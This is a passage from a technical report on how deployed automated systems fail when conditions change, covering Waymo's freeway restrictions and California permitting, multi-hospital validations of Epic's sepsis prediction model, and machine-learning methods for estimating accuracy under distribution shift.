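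A freeway ban also has drawbacks for Waymo and its passengers. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told The New York Times that airport trips account for much of the value Waymo could gain from freeways. Some passengers will take longer routes on surface streets, and others will ride with human drivers. The ban removes the risk to freeway workers but shifts some other risks to these trips, and nobody has published an estimate of the net effect.

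A restriction also keeps the company from collecting evidence, because cars that stay off freeways can't show that they handle closures. The DMV wants to see that before it lifts the ban. Waymo's tests with trained staff behind the wheel are a sensible way to get this evidence, but their value depends on counting every time a person had to intervene.

When a failure is urgent and poorly understood, the company should first restrict the service, using a boundary the car can't easily miss. To bring the service back, it then has to repair the failure, and it should keep the broad restriction until there is evidence that the repair works. Waymo returned to freeways in April and June after improving its software and operations, but the failures soon recurred.

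### What California requires before an ODD grows

A company applying for a DMV permit to deploy driverless cars in California must name its ODD. Under rules that the California DMV (2025) proposed to amend, it must also certify that the cars are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside that domain. An engineer can demonstrate this fairly easily for a boundary on a map. It is much harder for conditions the car has to recognise on the road, because a car cannot apply a rule against entering closed lanes if it mistakes a closed lane for an open one.

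To carry passengers in a larger area, a robotaxi company may need approval from the California Public Utilities Commission as well as the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The DMV widened Waymo's permitted area on 21 November 2025, but the company still needed the commission's approval before it could serve San Diego, as CBS News reported. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) asked the commission in January to approve an updated passenger safety plan, and the public then had 20 days to protest.

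On 28 April 2026 the DMV adopted rules that let it restrict part of a company's operations without revoking the whole permit. The freeway ban is one such restriction. According to Sierra Daily News, the rules also add safety criteria for permits and standards for remote staff, and they let local officials declare emergency zones that driverless cars must leave or avoid. Such a zone could keep cars away from a flood once an official knows about it.

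These approvals apply when a company asks to operate in new places or conditions. Such a review would not have prompted anyone to look for the school-bus fault, because the ODD had not changed. A software release had changed how the cars behaved in the same cities, around the same buses.

### A safety case that can detect change

People usually write a safety case for the environment they expect. To keep it valid in service, they need to attach a metric, called a safety performance indicator, to each important assumption. They also need to decide in advance what value counts as a violation and what will happen if one occurs.

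Suppose the claim is that a fleet enters no more than one in every 10,000 freeway closures it passes. If the fleet passes 2,000 closures a week, it should enter no more than one every five weeks on average. The operator might set a rule that automatically suspends freeway driving if the fleet enters two separate closures within a week. If the claim is true and entries are independent, chance would trigger the rule in fewer than one week in fifty. The rule counts closures rather than cars because several cars failing at the same closure are one failure repeated.

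A second rule could act faster by having the operator warn all the other cars away from a stretch of road as soon as one car enters a closure there. Three cars entered the closure near Burlingame, and such a warning could have kept two of them out if enough time passed between their entries.

The operator should also watch the environment for changes that come before any failure, such as a rise in closures missing from the maps or a new city whose fast roads flood more often than those in the existing record. Waymo should have checked every assumption about water before starting service in San Antonio, just as a new trajectory should have prompted a check of Ariane's software. The first stranding in April was another opportunity to check those assumptions. Waymo's chronology for the flood recall starts with the second car, on 20 April, and describes no response to the first.

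In the school-bus case, monitoring allowed Waymo to notice an increase in violations, trace it to a particular release and correct the software before anyone was hit. But monitoring has to continue after the repair, with the same criteria for stopping the service. Otherwise the operator may treat the fault as fixed while the violations continue.

### The four questions

Waymo had identified most of these conditions in advance. It had limits for rain and a feature for dealing with buses, and its car recognised the flood in San Antonio. But Waymo defined the conditions too coarsely and considered each car separately. The fleet had a procedure for dead traffic lights, for example, but hundreds of cars following that procedure at once overloaded it.

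The published figures are counts of failures, not rates. Waymo's filings give the number of cars that entered closed lanes but not the number of closures the cars encountered. The same is true of floods and school buses. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a fix reduced the risk or the cars simply encountered the situation less often for a while.

Engineers understood the school-bus fault best because they could trace it to one change in one release, but violations continued after they corrected it. The June filing joined the causes of the construction-zone incidents with "and/or", so readers can't tell which cause affected which car. In November Waymo attributed the closed-lane incidents to "unusual circumstances" and had no fix to offer. No one could have used any of these explanations to calculate the risk in a new city.

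The filings on school buses, floods and construction zones describe what each fix changes but don't predict how often the cars will fail afterwards. The DMV's conditions for lifting the ban, as CBS News describes them, don't include a predicted failure rate either. A usable prediction would be that the repaired cars will enter at most one in 10,000 of the closures they encounter. By the rule of three, they would have to encounter 30,000 closures without entering any before the DMV could accept that prediction with 95% confidence.

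## Hospital prediction models used at new hospitals

Researchers can calculate a failure rate from hospital records, unlike from Waymo's filings, because the records cover every patient, every alert and who fell ill. Anyone with access to them can check how well a prediction model works at a new hospital. Researchers have done this many times for the Epic Sepsis Model, and the results differ a lot between hospitals.

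Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but the early signs are vague. Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software runs in more than half of US hospitals, released a model in 2018 that gives each patient a sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score at which staff receive an alert.

### The Michigan test of 2021

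Epic built the first version of its sepsis prediction model on data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals were already using the model when Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021).

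Their main measure was the AUROC, the probability that a patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who doesn't. It is 0.5 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect model. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63. At the alert threshold Michigan used, the model missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases while raising alerts in 18% of all hospitalizations. 12% of the alerts were right, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case.

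Epic replied that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do first and had picked a low threshold suited to a team that wants to flag many patients, as Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports. The point about the threshold is weak because the AUROC covers every threshold. Choosing another would have left it at 0.63, and a higher one would have missed more than 67% of the cases. Refitting the model to Michigan's patients might have helped. Epic also said that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. That is a real benefit, but it amounts to one patient for every 38 hospitalizations with an alert.

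The definition of sepsis changed along with the hospital, so the fall from Epic's figure to 0.63 does not measure the effect of moving the model to Michigan. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and excluded scores from after clinicians had intervened. Karandeep Singh, a member of the team, says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition. Measuring the effect of the hospital alone would have required using the same definition at both places.

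### The revised model at six health systems

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, though more than 100 organisations still ran the first version. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. To compare the health systems, they set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

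| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | False alerts among patients without sepsis | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 4% | 20% |

The second version did better than the first at all four sites. Wong and colleagues call the results consistent with Epic's own AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites, but only Oregon falls inside that range. Some misses are unsurprising, because a new site of the same kind as Epic's three has a 50% chance of scoring either above or below all of them.

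Two other evaluations from 2026 are consistent with this. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) found an AUROC of 0.89 at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals, using the sepsis definition the model was trained on. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, found an AUROC of 0.86 at three hospitals near Boston.

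Researchers had predicted the direction of the differences, though not their size. An earlier study of the model's first version, covering more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals, found that it did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The researchers suggested that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients, according to Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. In the 2026 results, the two lowest AUROCs were indeed at Michigan and Oregon, which are specialist referral centres. But chance alone would produce that ordering one time in six, and within Mass General Brigham the AUROC was only slightly lower at the academic hospitals (0.88) than at the community ones (0.90).

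The four systems in the table still differed after each had retrained the model on its own patients. The hospitals that Tuttle and colleagues studied had not retrained it, and their result of 0.86 is in the middle of the four systems' range. None of these studies compared the retrained and original models side by side, so we can't tell from them how much retraining helps.

### What differs between hospitals

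Prediction is easier in some groups of patients than in others. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Emergency patients range from the barely ill to the dying, but most intensive-care patients have abnormal readings, so those about to develop sepsis would be harder for any model to distinguish. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (2024) shows the same effect in simulated data, where even an ideal predictor derived from the new population becomes more or less accurate as that population changes. Michigan's 0.82 may therefore be close to the best that a model with these inputs could achieve there.

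The way a hospital records the outcome can affect a model's measured performance as much as the hospital itself does. Dutta and colleagues scored one set of patients with one model, then checked the scores against three standard definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 depending on the definition, a range almost as wide as that across the four health systems in the table.

A model's measured accuracy can also depend on when doctors order tests and treatment. The first version of the sepsis model used antibiotics as an input, and doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes how researchers there retested that version on 77,000 patients. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted scores from the whole stay, 62% when they counted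 only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% when they counted only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. A model that picks up doctors' suspicions therefore looks accurate at a hospital where doctors are quick to suspect sepsis, but is least useful at one where they are slow to suspect it.

The second version depends less on such clues. At the four health systems, its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. Dutta and colleagues also report no significant loss before clinicians recognised sepsis, but their figures show the AUROC falling from 0.89 to 0.75 for scores from before the first order of lactate, a blood test used when doctors suspect sepsis. The second version also can't give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, so a slow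 laboratory can leave patients unprotected even if the model is excellent. Because the model needs this count, 30% of Michigan's sepsis patients had no usable score before they met the criteria, compared with 10% at Emory.

Finally, an alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition of sepsis that Wong and colleagues used. The model's alerts could therefore increase the number of patients counted as sepsis cases and make its predictions look more accurate. They found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new model went live, which is reassuring, but the old model had already been sending alerts at all four systems.

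Tuttle and colleagues obtained their AUROC of 0.86 by taking each patient's highest score, as most studies do, but nurses see alerts one at a time. When the researchers judged the scores hour by hour, the AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Staff can also mute alerts. When the researchers added an eight-hour silence after each patient's first alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53. They think early false alerts triggered silences that blocked later alerts that would have mattered.

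Developers mostly draw a narrow boundary around the model, for example with mammograms going in and a probability of cancer coming out, which leaves out the clinical work around it. The University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment* suggests treating the whole clinical team as the environment instead. It recommends a method called FRAM, which involves breaking care down into functions and examining how variation in one affects the others. For a sepsis alert, the functions would include drawing blood, running the test and muting the alarm.

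Google's eye-screening trial in Thailand is an older example of the same problem. Its model could detect diabetic eye disease in clear photographs about as well as specialists, but that measure of accuracy didn't account for conditions in the clinics. Beede and colleagues (2020) watched nurses use the system in 11 clinics, where some rooms were too bright for good photographs. The system rejected about a fifth of the images as too poor to grade, and nurses had to refer those patients elsewhere. Slow internet connections also held up the queue.

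### When the disease is rarer

One effect of a new hospital is easy to calculate. Suppose a model raises an alert for 80% of the patients who develop a disease (its sensitivity) and stays silent for 90% of those who don't (its specificity). Where 10% of patients develop the disease, 1,000 patients produce 80 true alerts and 90 false ones, so 47% of alerts are right. Where only 2% do, they produce 16 true alerts and 98 false ones, and the share falls to 14%. With sensitivity $s$, specificity $c$ and prevalence $\pi$, the share of alerts that are right is

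$$\text{PPV}=\frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi+(1-c)(1-\pi)}$$

PPV stands for positive predictive value. The model is no worse at the second hospital, where it misses 4 patients per thousand, compared with 20 at the first. But staff at the second hospital see six false alerts for every true one, and may stop paying attention to them.

The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed. This requires the model's scores to have the same distribution at both hospitals among patients with the disease, and likewise among patients without it. The threshold, the definition of the disease and the timing of tests must also stay the same.

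For sepsis, predicting PPV by assuming that sensitivity and specificity stay the same can fail badly. Applying Michigan's sensitivity and specificity to MetroHealth, where sepsis is less than half as common, gives a PPV of 6%. The observed PPV was 20%, higher than Michigan's 13%, because far fewer of MetroHealth's patients without sepsis set off false alerts. Part of that difference may come from the threshold, which was set separately at each place. Tuttle and colleagues used one threshold for everybody, and their results by age are even further from the prediction. Sepsis occurred in 0.7% of patients under 34 and 7.0% of those over 69. If the younger group's sensitivity and specificity had carried over, 77% of alerts for the older group would have been correct. Only 14% were, compared with 23% for the younger group. Among patients without sepsis, 32% of the older group set off false alerts,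 compared with 0.8% of the younger group, because many older patients score as ill whether or not they are developing sepsis.

So prevalence alone is a poor guide when the reason for a higher rate of disease is that the patients are sicker in general.

### Different patients or a different link

An analyst can split a hospital model's loss of accuracy into a part due to different patients and a part due to a different relationship between inputs and outcome, as with the employment model in West Virginia and Maryland. Suppose that at a model's home hospital, 10% of patients have cancer, and the model makes wrong predictions for 30% of cancer patients and 10% of other patients. Its overall error rate is 12%. At a new hospital, 40% of patients have cancer, and the model makes wrong predictions for 40% of cancer patients and 12% of other patients, which raises its overall error rate to 23.2%.

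With the home error rates and the new mix of patients, the error would have been 18%. By this calculation, different patients explain 6 points of the 11.2-point rise and a different link explains 5.2. An analyst who instead changes the error rates first, keeping the home mix, will attribute only 2.8 points to the link. Cai and colleagues' method, which uses a population shared by the two hospitals, gives 3.5 points for the link. Such a split is therefore meaningful only if the analyst also states which population it refers to.

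The census experiments by Cai and colleagues show why it is useful to split a difference in performance by cause. When they left education out of the employment model, the link between the remaining inputs and employment differed between the two states, and adding education raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%. Another model was trained on data with too many people aged 25 or under, and reweighting that data raised its accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%. Where the training data included nobody over 25, they collected new data from older people. For the sepsis model, Wong and colleagues give several reasons why hospitals differ but don't estimate how much of the difference each explains.

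*Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* provides some direct evidence that the link varies. It compares nine services within a single hospital. In the emergency department, 95% of the clinical variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis, but in intensive care only 38% did. Only lactate had such an association in all nine services. Significance also depends on the number of patients, so these percentages may exaggerate the difference.

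Before a model is moved to a new hospital, the analyst has no outcomes from that hospital and needs to know why the two hospitals differ. Suppose doctors at the first hospital order a lactate test only when they suspect sepsis, while nurses at the second order it for every patient on arrival. A lactate order then signals a higher risk of sepsis only at the first hospital. If the analyst reweighted the first hospital's patients to match the second's share of lactate orders, the forecast would wrongly show a large rise in sepsis. Pearl and Bareinboim described the same problem using the example of language skill in Los Angeles and New York.

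The theory of transportability starts from a diagram of what causes what. The analyst marks every variable whose mechanism may differ between the two places, such as who arrives, who gets tested or how staff record the illness. The analyst then uses formal rules to determine whether the old results, combined with any data available from the new place, are enough to calculate the answer. Leaving a variable unmarked means assuming that its mechanism is the same in both places, and a doctor who has worked at both might know whether that is true.

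An analyst who can't justify such a diagram can still estimate a model's average error under the worst shift of a stated kind. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) describes a way to do this for a diagnostic model using a fixed set of test data. Like the limit on robotaxi risk in a new mix of conditions, this estimate covers only changes within the range of the recorded data. Other methods are meant to estimate accuracy at the new site from its unlabelled data, and the next section discusses how well they work.

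### Local validation and silent trials

Because forecasts are so uncertain, Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to validate the model on its own patients. The threshold alone justifies this, because the same threshold catches different shares of cases at different hospitals. Epic recommends a score of 25 for a first evaluation. Catching 60% of cases at Michigan takes a threshold as low as 14, so a threshold of 25 would catch fewer. At Emory, a threshold of 25 would catch more than 60% but produce extra false alerts.

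A hospital can start by testing the model on its old records, but these may contain values that nobody had entered yet when the model would have needed them. A silent trial avoids this problem by running the model on live data and storing its scores without showing them to staff. Mass General Brigham trained its version on about 250,000 encounters from early 2023, then ran it silently on 198,494 encounters between March and August 2024. Because clinicians didn't see the scores, the scores couldn't influence treatment or the recorded outcomes.

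Staff don't see the alerts in a silent trial, so it can't show how they will respond, such as whether they will ignore the alerts, mute them or give antibiotics to patients who don't need them. A cautious hospital would follow the silent trial with a limited launch, perhaps on a few wards. Hospitals that already rely on a model may not be able to turn off its alerts for a silent trial. Wong and colleagues wanted to test both versions silently but couldn't, because the four health systems depended on the alerts for patient care.

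Small hospitals also need a long time to collect enough cases. Measuring a sensitivity of about 60% to within 5 percentage points, at 95% confidence, takes around 370 sepsis patients. The two smallest hospitals in the Mass General Brigham trial had 102 between them in five and a half months. At that rate, they would together need about 20 months, by which time the patients or the software may have changed. They could pool data with other hospitals, but they would have to assume that those hospitals are similar to them.

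### Planned changes and monitoring under FDA rules

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some prediction software as medical devices. Under its 2022 guidance on decision support, software that raises an alert for a life-threatening condition such as sepsis counted as a device. By then, hundreds of hospitals had been using the first version of Epic's sepsis model for years.

A manufacturer that makes a significant change to an authorised device normally needs a new review. This is awkward for models that improve through retraining, so a law passed in December 2022 lets the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" in advance. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the planned changes, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission. The agency's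 guidance allows changes to differ between sites, such as retraining on each hospital's patient data.

These plans require the manufacturer to set performance criteria before it makes a change, which is much better than explaining the results afterwards. But they apply to changes in the software, and a hospital can change while the software stays the same. Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that sepsis alerts jumped at the 24 hospitals when COVID-19 arrived, even though they had fewer patients. A retraining plan alone would not have required anyone to act on that jump.

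Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused or contributed to. This works reasonably well when a pump breaks. But when a model fails to raise an alert for a patient with sepsis, the failure looks like an ordinary late diagnosis, and staff have little reason to blame the software. Detecting such failures requires regularly comparing the model's scores with patient outcomes at each hospital, and the FDA has no general rule that mandates this.

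### The four questions

By 2023, researchers had listed most of the relevant factors, including the share of patients with sepsis or cancer and the use of antibiotics as an input. They paid much less attention to the muting of alerts, although many hospitals do this to reduce the burden on their staff.

Researchers have measured the hospital's effect on accuracy well, but only at a few places. The three evaluations of the second version in 2026 cover 21 hospitals, mostly in systems with their own research staff, while Epic counts 731 hospitals that use it. The evaluations measure how well the model ranks patients, not how often patients are harmed. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that suggests better outcomes with Epic's model, which found a 44% fall in the odds of death from sepsis after one health system introduced alerts. They consider the study open to serious bias, partly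 because staff who look harder for sepsis will record more mild cases.

Researchers understand the mechanism well enough to say that sicker and more uniform groups of patients are harder to rank, but nobody could have used it to calculate the AUROC of 0.82 at Michigan or 0.92 at MetroHealth in advance.

Epic's range from three sites was the closest thing to a numerical prediction, and the results at most of the new sites fell outside it. A hospital could easily make a better prediction. Before a silent trial, it could use last year's records to predict the sensitivity and the number of alerts per day at its chosen threshold, with a range for each, and postpone the launch if the trial's results fall outside those ranges.

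## Experiments on predicting a model's accuracy on new data

The hospitals that tested the sepsis model differed in patients, staff and record-keeping all at once, so nobody could say how much each difference mattered. Machine-learning researchers can run a more controlled experiment. They train many models on the same data, test each one on new examples of the same kind and on examples that differ from that data, and see whether the first result predicts the second. Most of these experiments use models that sort images into categories, and they measure accuracy, the share of answers that are right.

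### Where accuracy and safety part

Accuracy gives every error the same weight. Suppose two models examine the same 1,000 tissue samples, 100 of which contain a tumour, and each makes 50 mistakes. The first misses 5 tumours and raises 45 false alarms, while the second misses 45 tumours and raises 5 false alarms. Both are 95% accurate, but the second is far more dangerous.

A system with poor accuracy can still be safe if it detects inputs it can't handle and passes them to a person. Higher accuracy does not always improve this detection. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 56 image models and finds that detection of unfamiliar inputs improved with accuracy up to about 76%, the level of a standard model. Above that level, detection got very slightly worse as accuracy rose (rank correlation −0.08).

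### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They plotted each model as one point, with its accuracy on familiar data on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on shifted data on the vertical axis. They stretched both axes with the probit transform $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which spreads out accuracies near 0 and 100%. On many datasets the points then fell almost exactly on a straight line:

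$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{new}})=a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{old}})+b$$

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small images in ten categories, and CIFAR-10.2 is a later imitation of it. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) tested models on both and fitted a line to the probit values of their accuracies, with a slope of 0.768 and an intercept of $-0.287$. A model that is right 90% of the time on CIFAR-10 has a probit value of 1.28, so the line gives $0.768\times1.28-0.287\approx0.70$, or 76% accuracy on CIFAR-10.2. A model that starts at 95% should reach 84%. The drop is large, but it is almost the same for all models that start at the same accuracy.

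These are some of the fits Miller and colleagues report. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit.

| Familiar data | Shifted data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | ImageNet-V2, a later imitation | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
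| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places, models pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

The satellite and wildlife images come from *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of 10 datasets with shifts that occur in real applications. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) reports that even methods that excel on artificial shifts still show substantial drops in performance on these datasets.

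The linear trend does not hold on a third WILDS dataset, Camelyon17. Models are trained to find tumours in tissue images from several hospitals, then tested on images from another hospital, which stains and scans its samples differently. Among models that were 95% accurate on the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95%. Averaging each model's results over ten training runs did not remove the spread.

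Miller and colleagues also offer a simple mathematical model of why a line might appear. Two equally common classes form clouds of points around $+\mu$ and $-\mu$, with the same spread $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier whose weights $\theta$ have length 1 is right with probability $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu/\sigma)$. The shift multiplies $\mu$ by $\alpha$ and the spread by $\gamma$, and also moves the centres by an amount $\beta$ along a random direction $\Delta$. The new accuracy is

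$$A_{\text{new}}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha\,\theta\cdot\mu+\beta\,\theta\cdot\Delta}{\gamma\,\sigma}\right)$$

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given $\theta$, so $\theta\cdot\Delta$ is close to zero, which leaves a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. The argument fails if the shift is not random with respect to the classifier, or if it changes the shape of the clouds. Miller and colleagues tested the second possibility by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. $R^2$ was only 0.44 when the noise was equally strong in all directions, but rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same shape as the natural variation between images.

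Drawing an accuracy line requires the correct answers for the shifted data, so the line can predict a new model's accuracy only in an environment where people have already tested other models. A company entering a new city or a hospital buying its first model faces the harder problem of predicting accuracy where nobody has tested a model.

### A threshold on confidence

Labels (the correct answers) are often expensive, but unlabelled inputs from the new environment are easy to collect. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) estimates accuracy from these inputs and the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to the answer it chooses. The average confidence is a crude estimate of accuracy, and it works only if confidence matches the true chance of being right. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026)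 cites earlier evidence that this match gets worse when the data shifts, even where accuracy partly holds up.

Garg and colleagues use confidence differently:

1. They measure the model's accuracy on labelled familiar data that it did not train on.
2. They choose a threshold so that the share of familiar examples above it equals that accuracy.
3. They apply the same threshold to unlabelled data from the new environment. The share of examples above it is the estimate of the new accuracy.

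Suppose a model answers ten familiar examples with confidences of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.72, 0.60 and 0.55, and gets eight right. The method sets a threshold that the same number of examples exceed, such as 0.65, though these need not be the eight the model got right. On ten new examples, the model's confidences are 0.98, 0.93, 0.88, 0.81, 0.74, 0.69, 0.62, 0.58, 0.51 and 0.45. Six exceed 0.65, so the estimated accuracy is 60%. Using the average confidence as the estimate would give 72%.

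Garg and colleagues then compared their estimates with the true accuracies. The best version of their method replaces the top probability with a measure of how spread out all the probabilities are. Its estimates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points on natural variants of ImageNet, 1.6 on Amazon product reviews and 2.7 on satellite images. Estimates based on average confidence were off by 6.0, 2.4 and 12.8 points, respectively.

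The errors were much larger when the new data contained subgroups absent from training, as when a model learns "dog" from some breeds and is then tested on others. On four such datasets, the threshold method was off by 6.6 to 18.3 percentage points and average confidence by 21.6 to 29.9. An estimate that may be 18 points out would not help anyone decide whether to deploy a model, and new subgroups are common when a model is moved to a new place.

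### Agreement between pairs of models

Baek and colleagues use the fact that anyone can check whether two models give the same answer without knowing which answer is right. Across many pairs of neural networks, they found that agreement on shifted data also followed a line when plotted against agreement on familiar data. Where accuracy followed a line too, the two lines nearly coincided. The simpler version of their method has four steps:

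1. Collect several neural networks trained on the same data. Saved copies from different stages of one training run also work, with somewhat larger errors.
2. For every pair, measure how often the two networks agree on familiar data and how often they agree on the new data.
3. Fit a line to these agreement rates, using probit axes.
4. Put each network's known accuracy on familiar data into the equation of that line.

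A second version also uses each network's agreement rates on the new data and solves for all the accuracies together. The table gives this version's average error in percentage points, next to the threshold method's error on the same models.

| Shift | Agreement method | Threshold method | $R^2$ of agreement line |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1, another imitation of CIFAR-10 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.997 |
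| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 0.996 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.993 |
| Satellite images | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.995 |
| Tumour images | 5.5 | 11.9 | 0.23 |
| Wildlife cameras | 5.0 | 12.1 | 0.42 |

The last column provides a check that the threshold method lacks. If the agreement rates don't fall on a line, the accuracies probably don't either, and the user has reason to distrust the estimate. This check would have flagged both the tumour and the wildlife datasets before anyone labelled a new image.

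However, the agreement line can fit closely and still overestimate accuracy. On CIFAR-10.2, it has an $R^2$ of 0.996, a slope of 0.839 and an intercept of −0.226. For a model that is 90% accurate on CIFAR-10, it predicts 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10.2, while the accuracy line gives 76%.

It is also unclear why the lines coincide. Baek and colleagues call the phenomenon unintuitive. The slopes and intercepts matched only for neural networks; for other models, such as random forests, agreement often followed a line, but a different one from accuracy.

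### Identical inputs with different correct answers

Garg and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can work for every shift. The argument needs four steps:

1. The method starts from a model, labelled data from the old environment and unlabelled inputs from the new one.
2. Imagine two possible new environments, A and B, that contain the same 100 inputs but have different correct answers for 20 of them.
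3. The model gives the same answers with the same confidence in both. Suppose it gets 90 right in A, including those 20. In B it gets only 70 right.
4. Since the inputs are identical, the method returns the same estimate for both. Whatever number it returns, it is off by at least 10 points in one of them.

More unlabelled data would not help, because it would be the same in A and B. The agreement check would not help either, because pairs of models agree equally often in both environments. The check can be useful on the shifts people usually encounter, but it can't be a guarantee.

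The two environments can be realistic. For example, a spam filter might mark every message that contains a link as spam. At the old office, half of all messages are spam, and links appear in 90% of spam and 30% of other messages. So 60% of all messages contain a link, and the filter is right 80% of the time. At a new office, only 36% of messages contain a link.

Two explanations fit the count of links equally well. One is that spam is rarer at the new office, but spam and legitimate messages each contain links as often as before. Then 10% of messages must be spam, because $0.9\times0.1+0.3\times0.9=0.36$, and the filter's accuracy falls to $0.9\times0.1+0.7\times0.9=72\%$. The other is that the new office's network blocks many messages with links, spam or not, before they arrive. A message with a link is then still spam 75% of the time, and one without a link is still legitimate 87.5% of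 the time, so accuracy rises to $0.36\times0.75+0.64\times0.875=83\%$.

Each explanation corresponds to an assumption that restores a guarantee:

- Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the chance of each answer for a given input stays the same. The new inputs must also be of kinds that occur in the old data. Reweighting the old errors to the new mix, as with the ages in Los Angeles and New York, then gives the 83%.
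- Under label shift, the mix of correct answers changes but the inputs that go with each answer keep their distribution, as in the earlier calculation for a rarer disease. Here the analyst first has to work out the new mix from the inputs, which led to the 72%.

Garg and colleagues show that an analyst can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy only if the data and assumptions together allow exactly one relationship between inputs and correct answers. In the example, the analyst would need to know whether the new office blocks messages with links.

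*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that methods for estimating performance without labels commonly assume that the link between inputs and answers stays the same. This assumption remains a limitation of current work. The paper tries to handle changes in the population and faults in the data together, since both can occur at the same time.

### Datasets where better models did worse

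Improving accuracy on familiar data can lower accuracy on new data if the gain comes from a misleading clue. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model that learns to recognise cows by the grass around them. Relying more on grass improves the model's accuracy on ordinary cow photographs but lowers its accuracy on photographs of cows in a desert.

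Researchers had found surprisingly few cases on standard benchmarks where models with higher accuracy on familiar data had lower accuracy on new data. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argue that earlier studies missed this pattern because of how they chose their models. They used the tumour images again, with ten networks that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. They retrained the last layer of each network 100 times, with ten random seeds and between one and ten passes through the data. In nearly every network, longer retraining raised accuracy on the familiar hospitals and lowered it at the new one. The pattern was even clearer when they trained models to rely on different clues.

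They then kept only the models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks on one chart. The downward slopes disappeared, and the points formed the vertical band that others had reported. They also found inverse relationships of varying strength on four of five other datasets. Someone who chose the model that was most accurate on familiar data would therefore sometimes have rejected the one that worked best in the new environment.

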